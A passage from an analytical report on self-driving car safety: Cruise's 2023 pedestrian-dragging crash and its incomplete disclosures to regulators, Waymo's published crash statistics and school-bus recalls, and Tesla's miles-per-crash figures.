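| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Rises to as much as 7.7 mph |
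| 5.8 | It registers a fault and begins an immediate stop | Not given |
| 8.8 | It reaches its final position | 0 |

The software tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether one might knock the other into it. After the first impact, the software recognised and tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected something occupying the space ahead.

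A separate collision-detection system then had to work out which part of the car had been hit, because that determined the car's response. It relied on the object's tracked position just before impact. The lidar sensors detected little more than the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, and the tracking data did not match her actual position. The system placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

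A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, Cruise had programmed the car to pull over to the outermost lane and stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it moved forward to find an acceptable place to stop.

A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Dan Luu, a technology blogger, wrote in his notes on the Quinn Emanuel report that the wheel was spinning on her leg. Without the wheel-speed fault, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

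Whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place is disputed. Exponent calculated that it had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan struck her. People typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. But software can react faster, and Exponent's figures show that the car could have stopped in time if its software had treated the first collision as a reason to brake. Exponent still wrote that the impact "may not have been avoidable". In a blog post about the findings, Cruise dropped the "may" and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

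GM's 2018 report had used a very similar situation as an example, explaining that the car could apply its full braking capability if a person suddenly entered the lane. On 2 October the brakes worked, but the software began braking about half a second after the pedestrian landed in the lane. Exponent thought earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but didn't calculate by how much.

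### The case the design had missed

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, examined the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He traced the dragging to the car pulling over, a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed to make its cars safer. Pulling over takes a car out of traffic and brings it to a minimal risk condition, but it is far more dangerous than staying still if someone is trapped underneath.

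The fault also lay in Cruise's rules, which let a car drive on after a side collision with a person without first finding out where that person was. This follows from Exponent's finding that the failure to keep recognising the pedestrian as a person had not affected what the car did after the impact. Exponent reached that finding because Cruise's collision system treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

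The design Cruise published in its 2022 safety report had the same gap. It ranked five "degraded states" by how much driving ability the car had left after a malfunction. In the mildest, the car could finish its shift. In the third it pulled over, and in the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. None of the five covers what the car should do after hitting a person. The scheme did stop the car on 2 October, but only because the pedestrian's body had disturbed a wheel.

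Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, reject the idea that it was unforeseeable, and argue that a car that has just struck a pedestrian should not move until someone has located that person. Their argument is better because, although another car throwing a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path was unusual, engineers did not need to predict that to realise that a person hit by a car may end up under it.

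Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), proposes that after hitting a pedestrian, the car should wait for remote staff to confirm that it can move. Cruise had remote staff, but its car did not wait for them. The company told California officials that a remote operator was connected while the car moved forward, but that the car made the decision by itself. According to an internal message from the morning after the crash, the operator connected only after the car had moved. On either account, the operator had no chance to prevent the dragging.

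GM's statement about safe stops therefore did not hold in this crash, because the car stopped and then drove off with a person underneath. The words "in general" and "typically" allow for exceptions, and no public record shows how Cruise's cars behaved after most of their collisions, so the statement cannot be checked for the whole fleet.

Cruise kept two of GM's other promises that night. The data logger preserved enough information for Exponent to time events to a hundredth of a second. Emergency crews spoke to remote staff through the car and repeatedly told them not to move it.

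### Who knew about the dragging

Some of Cruise's contractors had evidence of the dragging almost immediately. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote operator later recalled seeing and hearing "the bumps", and another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify these accounts because one operator declined an interview and the other did not reply. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car's final position and took more than 100 photos and videos. The photos and videos were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m., but the database does not show who looked at them.

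Cruise executives wanted to correct early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and managers spent the night working on that. By 9:32 p.m. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but ended before the dragging. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which did show the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's systems did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m.

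At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved again. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under the car as it moved, he replied, "I believe so." More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting where attendees discussed the dragging. During it, the chief operating officer told six other senior leaders, including Vogt, that the car had moved one to two car lengths.

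The senior leadership team met at 6:45 and decided not to correct its public statement. Overnight, before they knew about the dragging, communications staff had drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They kept using it into the afternoon, when senior members of the team knew that the car had moved again. CNBC and ABC News both published versions of it. The head of communications later argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press", which may be true but doesn't justify giving reporters a false account.

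Engineers presented a chart of the car's movements to the leadership team at 12:40 p.m. Safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it because they thought one crash was too little evidence to outweigh the cars' overall record. GM had called safety the "gating metric" for Cruise's growth, but without a published threshold, nobody can show that the decision broke that promise.

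### What regulators saw and heard

Cruise's staff planned to play the 45-second video to officials and answer questions about it. Several of them told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself". Wood played it from his home computer, which had a poor connection. On 3 October Cruise briefed five sets of officials:

| Time | Officials | What they saw | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
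| 10:05 a.m. | The mayor's transport adviser | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | A video that froze or went blank | No |
| 11:30 a.m. | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| About 12:30 p.m. | The CPUC, by phone | No video | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, clearly and several times | Yes, after officials asked |

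The NHTSA meeting is the most revealing because Cruise's staff had prepared to be asked about the movement after impact. In a planning session that morning, Cruise's deputy general counsel called it the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case NHTSA raised it. At least two participants recalled that Wood paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never resumed it. NHTSA's staff hadn't seen the movement and didn't ask about it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Afterwards the team marked the question "[Not discussed]" in its notes.

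Wood also said, or agreed with a regulator who said, that nobody would want to move a car with a pedestrian underneath it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. that day. Three weeks later, Wood's colleagues worried that NHTSA could have taken the remark to mean that the Cruise car had never moved with the pedestrian under it. Quinn Emanuel thought Wood was probably talking about the rescue.

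The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting said that Wood had played the full version, and a forensic check of his computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought he had probably played the full video, but considered the dispute "beside the point" because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging. At 8:28 on the morning of the meeting, Cruise's head of government affairs had emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that omitted the dragging. The DMV received the full video on 13 October, ten days after the meeting.

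In a similar dispute, a Cruise employee said he had offered to show the video to a CPUC analyst, and some internal messages support him, but the analyst swore that the employee had made no such offer. The CPUC received the video on 19 October. Fortune (2024), citing documents that Bloomberg News had reviewed, reported that Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. If so, Cruise's account to them was misleading as well as incomplete.

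The afternoon meeting with city officials shows that Cruise could easily have informed the others. Two Cruise employees there watched the full video for the first time, and both immediately noticed that the car moved again. One compared it to a "jolt of lightning".

Cruise had previously explained its software's decisions to NHTSA in more detail. In a 2022 recall report that NHTSA published, the company said it had met with the agency several times after an earlier crash and presented its analysis of why the car had stopped where it did. This is Cruise's own account, but it suggests that the company knew how to give a regulator more than a video.

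### The false report and the question of intent

NHTSA's Standing General Order, the federal crash-reporting rule, required a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted Cruise's description said he did not know about the dragging. He sent the draft for approval to the deputy general counsel and a second lawyer. Both had attended the NHTSA meeting, and the second lawyer had written in a message that the video "cut out before the vehicle started moving again". Reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and removed a line about damage to the car. Nobody discussed adding the dragging to the report, which Cruise filed at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October.

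In the follow-up report, due after ten days, Cruise stated that there were "no updates". The paralegal had asked colleagues for news and received a reply about the pedestrian's medical condition, which he assumed covered everything. No lawyer reviewed the report. Cruise first described the dragging in its 30-day report in early November, after GM pressed it to. Forbes had already reported it on 6 October.

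Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees tried to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Its best argument is that hiding the dragging from regulators would have made little sense, because Cruise gave NHTSA the full video an hour before filing the incomplete report and showed the video to city officials an hour after filing.

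Other evidence in the same report conflicts with this. Two employees reported hearing that a colleague was relieved after the DMV meeting, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief does not prove a plan to deceive. That is correct, but the relief suggests that some staff understood what the DMV had missed and chose not to point it out.

In November 2024, ten months after the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge described Cruise's conduct as more serious than Quinn Emanuel had, but prosecutors agreed with the firm on the main facts, including the technical problems and the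 delivery of the full video that afternoon.

Cruise's admission of the charge carries more weight on intent than the conclusion of a law firm working for Cruise and GM, which had found the evidence insufficient. Companies sometimes accept charges to avoid the risk of a trial, and the admission does not show which employees intended what. But it does establish that Cruise's written report was false, and the company can no longer blame the omission only on a bad internet connection.

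GM's 2018 promise on incident reports covered state and local rules, but Cruise was proven to have violated a federal order that did not yet exist in 2018. It is less clear whether Cruise also broke GM's promise on state rules. The DMV required some crashes to be reported in writing, but Cruise understood that rule to cover only cars with a testing permit, and the car in this crash had a deployment permit. The CPUC accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days, and Cruise offered $75,000 to settle.

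### Penalties and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It cited the car's behaviour after the crash and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover at the 3 October meeting. That morning Vogt published a blog post claiming that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, including the full video. The CPUC later objected that this was misleading. Within days of the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless service in every city.

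In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA that the updated software would have kept the car where it was on 2 October. Vogt and other senior leaders left, and in December Cruise cut 24 per cent of its staff.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in a September 2024 consent order. By then, Cruise had also added missing detail to its reports on four other crashes. The order required Cruise to tell NHTSA how many miles its cars drove, how many had no driver, what each major software update changed and which traffic laws the cars broke. Cruise also had to explain the benchmarks it used to judge safety, the kind of detail GM's 2018 report left out when it mentioned performance thresholds without stating them.

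The criminal case added a $500,000 fine. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would not pursue the charge if Cruise cooperated, set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it every year. They credited Cruise for publishing the Quinn Emanuel report and for parting with the employees responsible. The two federal penalties totalled $2 million, but the permit suspension probably cost Cruise far more, because it ended the company's driverless service in its home city.

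In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. NHTSA closed its investigation the following month. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three people were injured. In all five, the car had taken evasive action. Cruise had described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA gave no dates for the other two injuries, so they may have happened after the October crash.

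The recall addressed what the cars did after a collision, not how well they avoided one. NHTSA closed the case partly because Cruise had ceased operations and none of its software was still running on public roads. Nobody outside the company can now check whether the update would have kept a car stopped when a person was underneath it.

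## Waymo: published crash data and a recall that may not have worked

Cruise did part of the analysis itself when it compared its first million driverless miles with human driving. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, publishes crash and mileage data for 271.3 million driverless miles, so outsiders can recalculate its results. Those results suggest that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked.

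### What Waymo has published since 2017

Waymo's first safety report, in 2017, mainly described its engineering process. In the announcement, Waymo listed 3.5 million miles of road tests, backups for steering, braking and power, and "a deep understanding and adherence to" its operational design domain. The public can't check whether Waymo stays within that domain, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep that field of their crash reports confidential.

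The September 2020 edition, Waymo (2020), covers NHTSA's 12 safety elements and names the company's methods for finding hazards. One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Waymo wrote that its tests show risks "have been reduced to the levels identified in the analyses", but it did not state those levels. A month later it published a technical paper on how it decides whether a system is ready for the road. The paper grouped the methods under hardware, driving behaviour and operations, and explained how senior staff weigh the results, but it did not specify what result would stop a release.

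Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company builds a safety case by supporting a broad claim with narrower claims and evidence for each. Like Uber's framework, it lets outside engineers criticise the structure of the argument. It does not include the completed case, so Waymo's release thresholds and internal risk estimates remain private. The paper also says Waymo must keep checking safety after a release. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) presents its crash results as part of this continued checking.

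In January 2022 Waymo sued California's DMV to keep some of the safety information in its driverless-permit application private. The DMV had received a public-records request for the application, and Waymo argued that parts of it were trade secrets, including its plans for emergencies and the limits on its cars in San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills. A Sacramento judge granted a preliminary injunction the next month. The DMV could still read the whole application, but the public lost a direct way to compare Waymo's general statements about the conditions its cars can drive in with the details it gave the state.

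The crash data are much more open. Since late 2024, Waymo has let anyone download its crash data and its mileage by small map area. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, identified no other developer that had done this for a driverless fleet by December 2025. (Tesla's crash statistics mostly concern a driver-assistance system.) Waymo also lists the identification number of every federal crash report it counts, so researchers can look up each report and check how Waymo classified it.

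By contrast, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it compares only the mix of crash types and does not use mileage data.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. The company has since extended the analysis to June 2026.

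Waymo calculates its injury rate by counting the crashes it reported to NHTSA in which someone was allegedly injured, regardless of fault, and dividing by its driverless miles. The human benchmark starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, then add an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 per cent of all injury crashes.

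The results for 271.3 million miles are below. The counts in the last two rows follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
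| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All injury crashes, including other types | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |

If we take the benchmark as exact, a standard Poisson calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 79 to 85 per cent for the overall reduction in injury crashes. The interval for crashes with a serious injury or death is wider, at 85 to 99 per cent, because Waymo had only about three such crashes. Chance can't explain differences this large, but errors in the benchmark could explain part of them.

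The benchmark matters most in the city-by-city results. Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly steady across the five areas, at 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles mainly because the benchmark is much higher in San Francisco. The allowance for unreported crashes has a smaller effect. Without it, the overall reduction would fall from 82 per cent to about 75.

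Kusano and Scanlon work for Waymo and chose the benchmark, so studies by outsiders are especially useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, released one in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. They used data from 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*.

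Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which almost matches Waymo's figure. IIHS also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often. This suggests that in most of the 88 front-to-rear crashes in the table, another driver hit the Waymo.

The institute's results varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* gives a crash rate 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo must report even very minor contact, so IIHS had to judge which of 736 crashes a human driver would have reported to the police, and settled on 22 per cent. That judgement affects the 68 per cent figure more than the injury figure, because each federal report must state whether anyone was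 hurt.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. In 25.3 million miles of driving, Waymo's cars produced 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population, according to the literature review in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were almost as large compared with recent cars that had driver-assistance features. Waymo did this research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it isn't independent either. But three data sources with different weaknesses all show a large reduction in injuries, so I would need a strong reason to doubt it.

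Critics mostly dispute what the result means. The human average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA called that average a "way too low" bar. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The results are good evidence about the streets Waymo has served and much weaker evidence about freeways or new cities.

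### The RAVE checklist

A company that studies its own crashes makes dozens of choices that could favour its product. The *Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) makes 15 recommendations for good practice in such studies. Four of its 15 authors worked for Waymo, two for Cruise and two for IIHS, and the others came from insurers, research institutes and another developer.

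Under the checklist's quality recommendations, researchers should match the two sets of data so that both count the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road. They should also measure their uncertainty and, where they can't remove a bias, test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated system look worse. Waymo makes the less favorable assumption for serious injuries by adding no allowance for unreported human crashes. Under the transparency recommendations, researchers should describe the fleet, state the study's limits and give enough detail for someone with the same data to repeat the study. Waymo's downloads meet this last standard unusually well.

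The remaining recommendations are about interpretation. Researchers should state a specific question, draw only conclusions that the study design supports, and be careful about applying findings from minor crashes to severe ones, because the causes may differ.

The checklist improves a study but can't make it independent. Waymo assessed its own compliance, and a company could follow every recommendation and still choose to publish after an unusually good few months. In a later paper on scientific consensus, Waymo's own researchers, Scanlon and colleagues, propose further protections, namely benchmarks published in advance, justified reporting periods and access to data for independent researchers.

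### How many miles would it take to show fewer deaths?

Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's mileage provides little evidence about them. A fleet with a true rate of *r* fatal crashes per mile has a probability of e^(−rn) of driving *n* miles without one. To rule out a rate of *r* or higher at 95 per cent confidence, the fleet must drive enough miles without a fatal crash to bring that probability down to at most 5 per cent, which takes at least ln(20)/*r* miles, or roughly 3/*r*.

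Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this in 2016 to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a fatal crash. Scanlon and colleagues give the 2024 rate as 1.20, which lowers the requirement to 250 million.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles lie between these figures, but the calculation assumes no fatal crashes, and Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. With one fatal crash, the distance needed to show a rate below 1.09 rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. Waymo was driving about 50 million miles a quarter in spring 2026. At that pace it would reach 435 million in spring 2027, if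 no other fatal crash occurred.

The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, and it includes rural roads and freeways. At the 2024 rate, drivers covering Waymo's distance would cause about three deaths, so one or two unusual crashes could change the conclusion. The calculation also assumes that Waymo's software stayed the same over all those miles, though the company updates it regularly.

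Waymo's 95 per cent reduction is for deaths and serious injuries combined. It is good evidence that the cars are involved in fewer serious crashes, and it makes a lower death rate likely, but it doesn't measure that rate. Waymo wrote in its 2020 report that its technology "could save thousands of lives", a forecast that the crash data can't yet confirm.

### How the cars came to pass school buses

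Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too soon. Waymo explained why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. That feature caused no known problem with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could now classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

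Waymo wrote in its 2020 report that its testing "helps us understand how a change or failure in any part" of the system affects the rest. The August release involved exactly this kind of effect, because a change to prediction altered a decision about when to move. Waymo did not catch the problem before it deployed the software widely. It broke its commitment in this case, although by writing "helps" it did not promise that testing would catch every such problem.

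Monitoring after the release worked better. Waymo's staff identified the first known event, on 22 September, through field monitoring. In October engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo finished the installation eight weeks after the first known event, and its cars kept operating during school hours in the meantime.

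Others were finding violations too. Also on 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). News of the Atlanta incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from cameras on its buses. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo, a district police official told FOX 7 Austin.

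By 20 November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers wrote that five of the violations occurred after Waymo assured them on 5 November that updates were in place. They demanded that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school.

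Waymo had only begun installing the correction on 5 November, so those five violations don't prove that it failed, but they do show that Waymo reassured the district too early. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those hours or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused to suspend service because it considered its fixes sufficient.

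Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Announcing the decision three days later, the company said it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). That claim cannot be checked without knowing how often the cars encountered stopped school buses before and after the updates. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo for the number of these encounters, but no public record gives it.

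The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and a narrowly defined fault. According to Waymo, cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then moved off too soon because their software classified them as blocking it. The company linked 12 citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions. The main correction might not help a car that misread a bus's signals or never slowed for it, because that would be a different fault.

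### The remote worker who answered "No"

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the correction, had a different immediate cause. The NTSB gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended.

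The car's first response was correct, but the software should not have let one wrong answer from a person hundreds of miles away override it. If the software can't tell whether a bus is loading children, it can keep the car where it is until the bus moves. Waiting would have held up traffic for a minute or so, which matters less than the risk to a child.

In 2020 Waymo wrote that its technology "takes care of all of the driving". Read literally, this was still true on 12 January, because the worker answered a question and never controlled the car. But the safety of the manoeuvre depended on the worker's judgement. Anyone assessing Waymo therefore needs to know how often its cars ask such questions, how often the answers are wrong, and when a car should disregard an answer. NHTSA had asked about the role of remote assistance near school buses almost six weeks before this incident.

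Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo moved. This supports Waymo's point that many people break the same law, but it doesn't excuse the company, which had announced a recall over its cars passing school buses the month before.

### The November 2026 query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate, so opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened this one because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. The agency will also investigate what caused the later incidents.

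Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) and St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) both report Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March. This could be true even if NHTSA is right, because the later incidents may have happened mostly between November and March. But a lack of citations is weaker evidence that the fix worked than a lack of violations would be, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket. Schools were also closed for part of the period.

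NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents happened after the update is also hard to interpret, because the total is not public. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo completed the update, while the period afterwards may cover most of a school year. Waymo was also driving almost twice as many miles a week by spring 2026 as in October 2025. The number of incidents could therefore have risen even if each encounter with a bus had become safer. Still, the later incidents show that the update did not end the violations.

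In its recall filing, Waymo stated that the corrected software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped for a school bus. That statement can't be checked for now. If NHTSA finds that the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones, Waymo will have broken that commitment. If the later incidents came from wrong answers by remote staff or from other faults, the software change may have worked as described, and Waymo's mistake was defining the problem too narrowly.

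### Why both records can be accurate

Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed the school-bus problem, because the company knew of no collision that resulted from it. A car that passes within a few feet of a child without hitting anyone just adds to the total of miles driven without a crash. Even if one of these violations had injured someone, it would have been one crash among about 183 and would barely have changed the average.

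An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Human drivers make different mistakes, but Waymo's cars share software, so one faulty release can produce the same dangerous behaviour in several cities within weeks. That behaviour endangers particular people, in this case children boarding a bus, who gain little from fewer crashes at intersections. Because the software is shared, one good correction can also reach every car in under two weeks.

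A better test of the safety process would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally before and after each update, and the same share for human drivers. Waymo's Safety Board has seen information on the human rate, and NHTSA has asked for the number of encounters. The data Waymo invites the public to check includes neither.

Waymo's cars have mishandled other hazards besides school buses. In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall because its cars could slow down for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It issued a further recall because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so its headline figures also excluded this risk. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed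 a remedy, though it had refused a similar restriction during school hours in Austin.

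## Tesla: safety statistics without a self-assessment

Waymo publishes crash statistics alongside documents about its engineering, but Tesla has argued for its safety mainly with statistics. It has published miles-per-crash figures since 2018, yet it is not among the 26 companies on NHTSA's index of safety self-assessments. Its absence was understandable at first, because the index covers SAE Levels 3 to 5 and the systems Tesla sells to drivers, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2 and need a person to watch the road. That explanation doesn't cover Tesla's robotaxis, some of which now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

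Tesla's crash rates describe only past driving, whereas a self-assessment can contain promises that a company later keeps or breaks. The main question about Tesla's figures is therefore whether the company made a fair comparison.

### Which crashes and which miles

Tesla's cars alert the company when they crash. For its original reports, Tesla counted a crash if the alert showed that an airbag or other restraint had deployed, which it said happens in nearly any crash at about 12 mph or above. It also counted a crash against Autopilot if the system had switched off within five seconds before impact. Tesla said it did this to keep its statistics "conservative", according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*. Outsiders couldn't check the count, because Tesla published the average distance between crashes but not the numbers of crashes and miles used to calculate it.

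Tesla reported 0.18 crashes per million miles with Autopilot, against a US average of 1.53 (Bleakley, 2023, *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD*). For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it (Collision Repair Mag, *Self Assessment*).

But people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system has 1.2 crashes per million miles on freeways and 3.5 on other roads, while human drivers have 1.0 and 3.0. The system is worse on both kinds of road. Now suppose that each drives 100 million miles, but the system does 90 per cent of its driving on freeways and the humans only 30 per cent:

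| | Freeway miles | Freeway crashes | Other miles | Other crashes | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 90 million | 108 | 10 million | 35 | 1.43 |
| Human drivers | 30 million | 30 | 70 million | 210 | 2.40 |

If the system drove the same mix of roads as human drivers, it would have 2.81 crashes per million miles, 17 per cent more than they do. It appears to crash 40 per cent less often because it drives a different mix of roads.

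### Adjusting for roads and drivers

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) made this correction for 11 quarters of Tesla's reports, from July 2018 to March 2021. It compared Teslas on Autopilot with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on.

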